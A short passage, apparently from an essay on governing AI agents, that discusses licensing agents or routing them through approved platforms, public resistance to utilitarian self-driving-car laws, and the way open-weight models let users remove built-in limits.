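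Rules that apply to every provider would remove this competition. Hadfield and Koh suggest that some agents may need a licence, as doctors and lawyers do, or may have to work through approved platforms. Such rules might be unpopular. In research by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants disapproved of laws that would force cars to minimise total deaths, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law. Users can also download and modify open-weight models, so a limit built into a model works only if users leave it in place. A service can check agents' behaviour before letting them in, whichever model they run.
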